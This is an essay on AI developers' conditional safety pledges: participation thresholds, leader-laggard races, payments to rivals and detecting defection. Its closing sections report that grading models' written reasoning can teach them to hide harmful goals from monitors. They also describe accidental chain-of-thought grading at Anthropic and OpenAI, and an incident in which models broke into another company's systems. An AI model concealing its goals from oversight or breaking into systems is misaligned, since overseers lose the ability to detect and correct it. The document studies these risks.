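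In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

Estimates from the AI Futures Project's model partly support that complaint. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model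 to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two". The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The estimates all come from one model with wide uncertainty, so their agreement should add little confidence.

Lifland projects that the six-week training delay has even less effect, putting off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days because other research continues meanwhile. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, the delay may also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks,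 since the research that continues helps the company keep up.

Investors did not obviously object to Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in its stock market listing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Many things can move a share price in one day, but the rise is at least one piece of evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a short delay.

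These steps weaken Sacks's charge but do not refute it, because a leading company can accept some costs and still profit from rules that cost its rivals more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for it to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself. The November outline partly addresses his objection by giving the government the power to block models. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with that law. A company looking for protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either.

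Anthropic's lobbying has been messier. In early December, Amodei responded to critics of a leaked draft the company had written for a federal AI law. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, he admitted that the company should not have presented the text as something like a finished bill and that its clause on overriding state laws was too broad. Someone who suspected regulatory capture would have predicted a broad override. Amodei denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter rules and said it would support state and federal bills that contained his five elements.

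## How many developers must join, and what about those that stay out?

A participation threshold can be too high as well as too low. In the flat-cost version of the five-developer example, each adoption costs the adopter 3 units and gives all five developers 1, so full adoption leaves each with 2. If the contract takes effect at four signatures and all five sign, any one of them can raise its payoff to 4 by withdrawing, because the other four stay bound. Those four then get 1 each. With a threshold of five, nobody gains by withdrawing, because that ends the contract and leaves everyone with 0. But a single refusal to sign has the same result, even if the only reason for it is legal caution.

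A contract with the lower threshold can fail too, because every developer would prefer to be the one that stays out. Suppose the five decide separately and are all equally likely to sign. Signing helps a developer if exactly three others sign, because the contract would fail without it, but leaves it 2 units worse off if all four others sign. The expected gain and loss balance when each developer has a two-in-three chance of signing, and the contract then takes effect only 46% of the time.

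If the developers could agree on who stays out, they would average 1.6 units each. A threshold of five gives them 2 units each if all five sign, so its expected payoff is higher only if the chance of that is above 80%. If they decide independently, each must be about 96% likely to sign.

In the stag hunt, a threshold of four is clearly better, because once four have signed, the fifth gains by joining them.

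### What environmental treaties suggest

Economists have studied this problem mostly through treaties on shared resources such as the atmosphere. No third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models of such treaties. The first determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories together. The second treats the treaty as a game that the countries repeat indefinitely, and allows only punishments that the members would not later agree to call off. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

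The example of the five developers shows why. If the agreement has no formal threshold, its members do whatever is best for the group. With three members, each adoption costs 3 and brings the group 3, so they gain nothing by adopting. With four, each adoption brings the group 4, so they adopt. If one of the four left, the other three would stop adopting, and the departing member's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. A member could leave a group of five without this loss, because the remaining four would keep adopting. The agreement therefore settles at four members, who produce 8 of the 10 units available to the industry. With twenty developers, it would still settle at four members but would produce only 68 of a possible 340 units.

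Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proves for a game of this kind that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, that limit can be below three or can be 200 or more. In the example, whether all five developers join depends on the cost of the practice. At a cost of 4.5, no group smaller than five comes out ahead, so all five stay in, but each gains only 0.5. At a cost of 1.5, two adopters are enough and the other three benefit without adopting, although full adoption would have given everyone 3.5. This is consistent with the conclusion of *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, that cooperation among a great many countries lasts only when there is little to gain from it. According to the study, prospects are better when a problem involves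 only a few countries, and frontier AI may still involve few enough participants.

A formal threshold lets the parties change these incentives. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, asked why countries that would like to free-ride agree to a minimum participation threshold. In their three-stage model, countries choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. The threshold sustains a partial coalition, and some countries stay out of a treaty whose entry rule they helped choose. Five identical developers with a flat cost would do better to choose full membership, since 2 is more than 1.6. They would have a reason to settle for four if they expected one of them to refuse whatever the terms.

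The comparison with treaties is imperfect because the list of countries hardly changes, while a company that could not compete at the frontier when the others signed may be able to a year later.

### What should the threshold count?

The simplest way to set the threshold is to count companies. The list is short in the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, so a threshold set as a share of all capable companies could be out of reach. A count also treats all companies as equal, but five signatures would mean little if none came from the three leaders. The contract should therefore name the companies that must sign before it takes effect.

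Counting computing power would give large developers more weight. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one. On that figure, a contract that needed 80% of the two countries' computing power could take effect without any Chinese developer signing. That would be a mistake, because national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one developer to match its American rivals (*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study by the think tank CSIS). A company with a few per cent of the world's chips might manage that for now, although CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030.

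Market share is a poor measure because it changes quickly. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 and ranked in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of that month. Market share indicates who might take customers from the signers, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

The remaining option is to count every developer within some distance of the frontier. This fits the purpose best, but the distance is hard to measure. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The sample pledge covers models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, so it would have covered the leading Chinese developer only some of the time. Epoch AI also finds that in the first months of 2026, the best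 models that anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed models.

Other measures of the gap between the best American and Chinese models differ widely. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. But when the US and British governments tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, on cyberattack tasks in July, it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

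The gap between models on a single index can also change a lot within weeks. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model in the testing company Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). By 8 December, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places (Huxiu, 2026, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？*). New American models account for some of the change, but the index had also changed to give more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks for AI agents.

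Even when a gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier one exactly, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Comparing it with the next model above gives a different answer from comparing it with the next model below, and scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines. A contract should therefore fix the test and the method for its whole term, and use a wide margin, perhaps 12 months, so that one new release does not change which developers count.

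### How much can signers afford while others carry on?

A capable developer that stays out can take customers from the signers or cause the disaster they are trying to prevent. On the second danger, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

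That depends on how the risks combine. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a safety practice cuts this to 1%. The total risk is 41% if nobody adopts the practice, 13.5% if four do, and 4.9% if all five do, so four adopters would remove most of the danger. Leicht would be right if the developer that stayed out were far more reckless than the rest, or if it grew by taking business from the careful developers. In those cases, it makes sense for the commitments to take effect only if that developer joins too.

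The best-known statement about non-signatories concerns national security. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, would limit how much developers in democracies could slow down. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if these developers slow by more than that lead.

His reasoning is arithmetically correct if outsiders keep moving at the signers' old speed. If the signers have a seven-month lead and stop completely, outsiders catch up after seven months. If the signers instead continue at half speed, outsiders catch up after 14 months, by which time the signers have done seven months' work and are again seven months behind their original schedule. Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is the same. A lead of Epoch AI's average length would therefore be too short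 to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for.

The assumption about speed is doubtful, though, partly because some outsiders learn from the leaders. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). A developer that relies on this method has less to copy when the leaders slow down. It could still catch up, but it would need more ideas of its own to pull ahead.

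Parrack disputes the limit, arguing that the main American advantage is in computing power, where the lead is several years, and that the few months' lead in research matters less. A leading American company might have about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then keep pace while running at a little over half speed. Parrack adds that recklessness also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could erase their lead.

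The record since 2023 does not show an advantage of that size. If American developers had been 1.9 times as fast throughout, their lead would have grown by almost 11 months a year, but it has never exceeded 14 months in total. Copying may explain part of the difference. Parrack also expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, so the past is not a decisive test. Still, a company that slowed to half speed based on this estimate would be taking a considerable risk.

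Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies cannot. If three American companies split their country's computing power equally, each would have about three times as much as a fully pooled Chinese project, so each would still have an advantage, but a smaller one. It would be worse if export controls failed, because that would erode the advantage the argument depends on.

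Commentators also disagree about what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much, and for how long. The cyberattack results suggest that the answer could differ a lot between capabilities, which a single figure in months does not show. Signers with a long lead in the most dangerous capability may have more time to spare than the average implies.

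### Cheap practices and expensive ones

Most of this debate is about slowing down, which makes a developer lose more ground every month. But a training practice that adds a fixed percentage to computing costs sets a developer back only once. After that, the developer progresses as fast as before, a little behind where it would have been.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the safety rules under discussion when it appeared would add 1–2% to training costs. That would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. The essay equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress, and the same scale can be used to estimate roughly how much of a lead other safety requirements would take away.

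| Extra computing needed for the same performance | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

A pledge on a practice at the top of the table would hold almost whichever developer stayed out, while a practice at the bottom could use up an entire seven-month lead. Refusing to penalise a model for writing about cheating probably belongs near the top, and giving up rewards for shorter reasoning probably belongs somewhat lower. Keeping a model's reasoning in ordinary language could move down the table if hidden reasoning improves, and a pledge on it would then need the most capable outsiders to join.

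Commercial pressure from Chinese developers also looks weaker than it did. Huxiu reports that in the December ranking, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 15 points lower than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and cost five times as much per task. An American signer could therefore absorb a noticeable penalty before customers had a reason to switch to Zhipu, but it could absorb much less when competing with an American non-signatory.

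### What can signers do about outsiders?

A contract could require more of its members once others join. Suppose four developers agree to use the practice on 40% of their training runs, and on all of them once a fifth joins. If the fifth stays out, the four still get 0.4 each and it gets 1.6. If it joins, everyone gets 2, so it gains by signing and would lose by leaving again. But once the fifth has firmly refused, the four would do better to use the practice on every run, which would give them 1 each. A fifth developer that expects them to do this will stay out, because it would then get 4.

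The signers may also have to reconsider the threshold when a new competitor appears. If the contract lapses automatically whenever an outsider gets close to the frontier, a single newcomer can end it. A safer rule would have the signers meet within, say, 30 days to decide whether to invite the newcomer, lighten their own duties or continue unchanged.

Another approach is to base duties on the size of each training run, measured in total arithmetic operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose this for a treaty between states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A pledge on training practices could use the same structure with much lighter duties. Small developers would have no duties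 until they trained something large, and nobody would have to decide which companies are "major". But developers get more capability from the same amount of computing each year, so the limits would need regular revision.

Signers can also make the practice easier for everyone else to adopt by publishing how they do it. Amodei's November essay describes how published safety techniques can spread to other companies. If publication cut an outsider's cost in the example from 3 units to less than 1, the outsider would adopt the practice without signing anything, because its own adoption is worth 1 to it. Publication helps when a company doesn't know how to do something, such as design a good monitor, but it doesn't restore performance that the practice itself sacrifices.

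For expensive measures, governments would probably have to bring in the developers that stay out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China would likely last a couple of years, until the next country caught up. They therefore propose that the two countries use their influence to bring in nearly all the others, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions as a last resort.

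China's government has shown little interest so far, and its foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks this reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank, wants them to use their existing talks to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

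IFP also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead and buy time. Those controls may already matter. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Amodei likewise wants to negotiate with China while keeping the controls.

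A longer lead would let American signers make a more demanding pledge even if China didn't join. It would also give China more reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty, which Amodei wants to protect while he negotiates.

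## Do leading and trailing developers want the same deal?

The five developers in the earlier examples were equally matched, so they all wanted the same terms. Suppose instead that there are three developers, with A six months ahead of B and B three months ahead of C. Adopting an anti-scheming training practice causes a one-time delay of four months and doesn't otherwise affect a developer's speed. The table shows their resulting positions, in months.

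| Who adopts | B is behind A by | C is behind A by | Who is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 9 | B |
| A only | 2 | 5 | B |
| B only | 10 | 9 | C |
| C only | 6 | 13 | B |
| A and B | 6 | 5 | C |
| A and C | 2 | 9 | B |
| B and C | 10 | 13 | B |
| All three | 6 | 9 | B |

A can adopt the practices alone and stay first, although its lead shrinks to two months. If B adopts alone, it falls a month behind C. If all three adopt, the gaps don't change, which suits A very well because it keeps its full lead and its rivals' models become safer. C gains most if only A and B adopt, since it then overtakes B and comes within five months of A.

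B therefore has the greatest need for a conditional promise, and C's adoption is the condition that matters most to it. Promising "We will adopt if C does" protects B's second place. It also rules out C's best outcome, because C can overtake B only if B adopts and C does not. B would also want A to sign, because otherwise B would end up ten months behind the leader.

A's problem is different, because it loses bargaining power if it adopts first. B and C would each gain four months on A without doing anything, and a joint pledge would then erase that gain. They would therefore have a reason to refuse terms that, before A moved, would have left their positions relative to A unchanged. (Anthropic's duty to take extra care when it has a clear lead could give its rivals this kind of advantage.) A can keep its bargaining power by waiting for the others, but its own models go without the practice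 in the meantime, and the bargaining power isn't worth that if scheming is a serious danger.

These roles depend on how the delay compares with the gaps between developers. If the practice delayed its adopter by two months, A and B could each adopt it alone without being overtaken. If it delayed them by seven, A would need a promise from B. Delays also add up, so if A adopted a second four-month practice alone, it would fall two months behind B.

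"Six months ahead" can mean two things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI agreements between a leader and a follower, distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop before the follower caught up. If the follower moved at half the leader's speed, a calendar lag of six months would give the leader a catch-up time of 12 months. The example uses catch-up time, which a developer needs to know before it accepts a delay.

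### Why a close rival makes a leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race between unequal teams. Each team draws a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

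Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To match a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the safest the leader can be without inviting a challenge. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If its lead were twice as large, the chance would be 20%.

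A has a reason to prefer a joint pledge to adopting alone, because a joint pledge leaves its six-month lead intact. If A gives up four of those months by adopting alone, it may feel pressed to save time on other precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. With five teams, the risk is at least 60% in all three cases. This looks like a problem for pledges, since they need inspectors, who would learn about the developers they inspect.

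The result depends on the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model so that luck also plays a part. In this version, rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. On balance, the race is safer when rivals' positions are public than when they are private, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Small leads in frontier AI have not looked that decisive so far, since companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, but they could become so if a slightly better model can build a much better successor.

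In both models, competitors also choose their safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can watch each other and respond, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A pledge can avoid some of this conflict if its evaluators report whether a developer follows the practice but don't disclose how capable the developer's unreleased models are.

### When the trailing developer takes the risks

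In the version of Armstrong's model where everyone knows the positions, the leader always wins, so a trailing team can cause harm only by frightening the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a trailing side that can itself deploy. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which rises by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Only a state at level 3 can deploy without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on the states' enmity.

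The laggard's choice depends on how much it minds losing and how well its inferior technology works. If it doesn't much mind losing or its technology works poorly, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If it minds losing a lot and its technology works well, it deploys at the limit of its knowledge because that is its best chance of winning, and the danger falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level can win without cheating, but a runner slightly too far back can win only by cutting a corner.

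With three states, one leader and two laggards was the safest arrangement when enmity was low or the laggards' technology was poor. A three-way tie was safest when enmity was high and the laggards' technology was good. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard could be safest.

The model concerns rival states and weapons. A company that comes second can still be profitable, so its enmity toward rivals is probably lower than a state's. The model still suggests checking whether the terms of any pledge would push a capable developer further behind. If all three developers in the example adopt the practice and it delays each of them equally, none falls further behind. If B adopts alone, it falls from six months behind A to ten, and it may try to make up the time in less visible parts of its work.

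*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper sorts the possibilities into four groups. The outcome depends mainly on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning and how bad a catastrophe would be.

- Both pause, because each fears catastrophe enough to do so whatever the other does.
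- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone.
- The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less.

A conditional promise is most useful in the third case, where each side would pause if it were sure the other would too. It fails in the fourth case because the frontrunner would rather pause than race even if the laggard refuses. The laggard can work this out, so "we will pause if you do" gives it no reason to agree. C also has no reason to agree if it believes A will adopt the practice anyway.

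*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes even more one-sided restraint. The trailing firm always goes at full speed, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. The two pause together only when they are level. But the paper's model assumes that risk comes only from the most advanced capability in the industry, so a trailing firm does no harm by racing. That assumption is doubtful for scheming, since a trailing firm's models could deceive it even when the leader's models are far more capable.

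### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants' average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2,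 and players who tied got 50 each.

Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. The last column of the table gives the expected payoff for two who always chose Unsafe.

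| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Payoff to each if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but people did not. A separate test of people's appetite for gambling did not predict their choices either. But the 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

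The scoring may explain why the higher risks deterred so few people. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds. Even in the 90% group, that one choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised the expected payoff from 59 units to about 99.

The paper's title refers to a later, unplanned analysis of 2,888 choices, in which participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, enough to take a person from a 50% chance to 43%. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each person's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other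 way, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The word "drives" in the title is too strong for these results.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. Among people who had just chosen Safe, those whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice also reflects what happened earlier in the race. All their measures together explain little of the variation between choices.

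The experiment leaves out what makes scheming a shared problem, since neither player's recklessness could hurt the other. Participants also played for a few pounds over about nine rounds and could not talk or sign agreements. Within those limits, the results support matching pledges more than special worry about laggards, because people responded to what their rival did, while their own position had little clear effect.

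### When the same practice costs more for some

The example assumes that the practice delays every developer by four months. A smaller company may need longer, because hosting evaluators or building a monitor takes a certain number of people regardless of company size. If the practice delays C by six months, then even when all three adopt it, C falls from three months behind B to five, and from nine months behind A to 11. Identical duties would then favour the two larger companies, and C could fairly object.

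The simplest remedy is for A to share its methods. Suppose A's code and advice shorten the delay from adopting to two months for both B and C, while A has already lost the full four. If all three adopt, A leads B by four months, down from six but twice the lead it would have after adopting alone. B can now adopt unconditionally, because it would stay a month ahead of C even if C didn't adopt. C ends up seven months behind A instead of nine.

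C would do even better if A adopted the practices and C did not, so A gets the most leverage by adopting them and sharing its safety methods only if C signs. But that means withholding the methods from a company that may badly need them. If C would use them without signing, A should publish them.

Better safety methods can also tempt a developer to take more risks. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity, a laggard deploys its technology at once if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, and waits if the chance is a little higher. Cutting the chance from 18% to 16% therefore makes the race as a whole more dangerous. This matters for anti-scheming methods because, if fear of scheming is holding a developer back, a partly effective method could remove the fear while leaving most of the danger.

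### Paying a trailing developer to join

A could also pay B and C to adopt. Suppose A has adopted alone and values each month of its lead over the runner-up at 5 units, while B and C each value a month gained on A at 2. If B and C now adopt too, A's lead grows from two months to six, which is worth 20 to A. B and C each lose four months, worth 8. A could pay each of them 9, and all three would be better off even before counting gains in safety. If A valued a month at only 3, it would gain 12 and could not cover their losses. So a leader that cares a lot about its lead may be easier to bargain with than one that doesn't. If all three had signed at the start, though, none would have lost time relative to the others, and A might not have had to pay.

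*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) identifies a problem with payments that continue over time. In its model, a leader pays a laggard to stop researching altogether. The laggard falls further behind each year, so its threat to restart weakens until the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard foresees this, it will restart while it still can, and a leader that expects the restart may never begin to pay. A training pledge should suffer less from this problem, because C keeps developing models and the gap need not grow.

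Under one proposal, the leader compensates the laggard with technology. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, and if either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. This keeps the gap between them constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays credible. In the analysis behind the proposal, such deals could sometimes survive even when one side could not monitor the other. The proposal's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

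When ordinary advances are valuable enough that the laggard would never give up, both sides accept the deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three discoveries ahead prefers not to share. Both accept only when the gap is two. By the same reasoning, A might find it worthwhile to secure B's cooperation but not C's, even though B's adoption depends on C's.

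Giving technology or money to a rival also makes the rival faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make disaster more or less likely depends on how many companies are competing. Giving C something it can use only for safety, such as evaluators' time or access to a monitoring system, would carry less of this risk, though it might also free some of C's own money for speed.

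### Lighter duties for those behind

Another way to get C to join is to ask less of it. If B and C apply the practice to half of their training runs and bear half the cost, the gaps are the same as when A shares its methods, with A four months ahead of B. But half of B's and C's runs then go without the practice, so sharing is better wherever it works. Asking less makes more sense when the cost comes from the practice itself, as with giving up rewards for shorter reasoning.

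Computer simulations of an AI race give some theoretical support for concentrating on a few developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found less unsafe behaviour when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, compared with when all had the same number. It suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. But the simulated developers differ in whom they compete with and imitate, not in who is ahead, so the result supports heavier duties for A only if others copy the leader.

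C's duties would have to increase as it approached the frontier. If they doubled once C came within three months of A, C would have a reason to understate what its models could do. A gradual increase would reduce that temptation, but someone would still have to measure the gap, which can change within weeks, and B and C would both have a stake in the result.

Developers could avoid much of this bargaining by signing before they know their positions. In the models of both Armstrong and Emery-Xu, competitors are safest when they don't know even their own capabilities, because none can tell whether cutting corners would help it. Real companies know a good deal about themselves, but much less about techniques that nobody has yet made to work at scale. A company that can't tell whether it will be A or C in a year has little reason to hold out for terms that favour either. It may already be getting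 too late to sign this early on keeping models' reasoning in ordinary language, since OpenAI presumably knows how much Astra gained from recurrent depth and its rivals may not.

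## How long could a defector go unnoticed?

A company that secretly skipped a safety practice it had promised to follow would avoid the cost while its rivals kept paying it. Game theorists call this defection, and the detection delay is the time before the other parties learn of it. A pledge can still work if detection takes some time, but a training practice is unusually easy to abandon in secret.

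### What outsiders can see

Anyone can see a product release, and a large data centre is hard to hide. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would locate AI chips through supply-chain records, electricity use and inspections. It would ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. At those sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. These measures could expose a secret training run but would not show what the training rewarded, because a run that grades a model's written reasoning needs about as much computing power as one that does not.

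The finished model may not show it either. A model that never writes about cheating may be honest or may have learned to hide it. Redwood Research illustrates the problem in its review of OpenAI's accidental grading of written reasoning. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes (attempts at a task). If the model had admitted to a harmful goal in one in a thousand of those episodes, and lost marks only then, just 15 episodes in a million would have pushed it to hide the goal. It could still have learned to do so, with no change in its score on OpenAI's monitorability tests. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%, but OpenAI's published evidence does not rule it out.

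Outside testing can also come too late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, because the incident happened much earlier in development.

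Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This objection applies more strongly to a pledge to build safe models than to a pledge to follow a particular practice, such as not grading models' written reasoning.

### Breaches that nobody intended

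A developer can depart from its own training practices without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the system that judged the model's behaviour, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. A technical error later exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Another error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview in about 8% of episodes.

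OpenAI discovered its breach when it built an automated system to search past training runs. The accidental grading had affected four successive Instant models, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and several other models.

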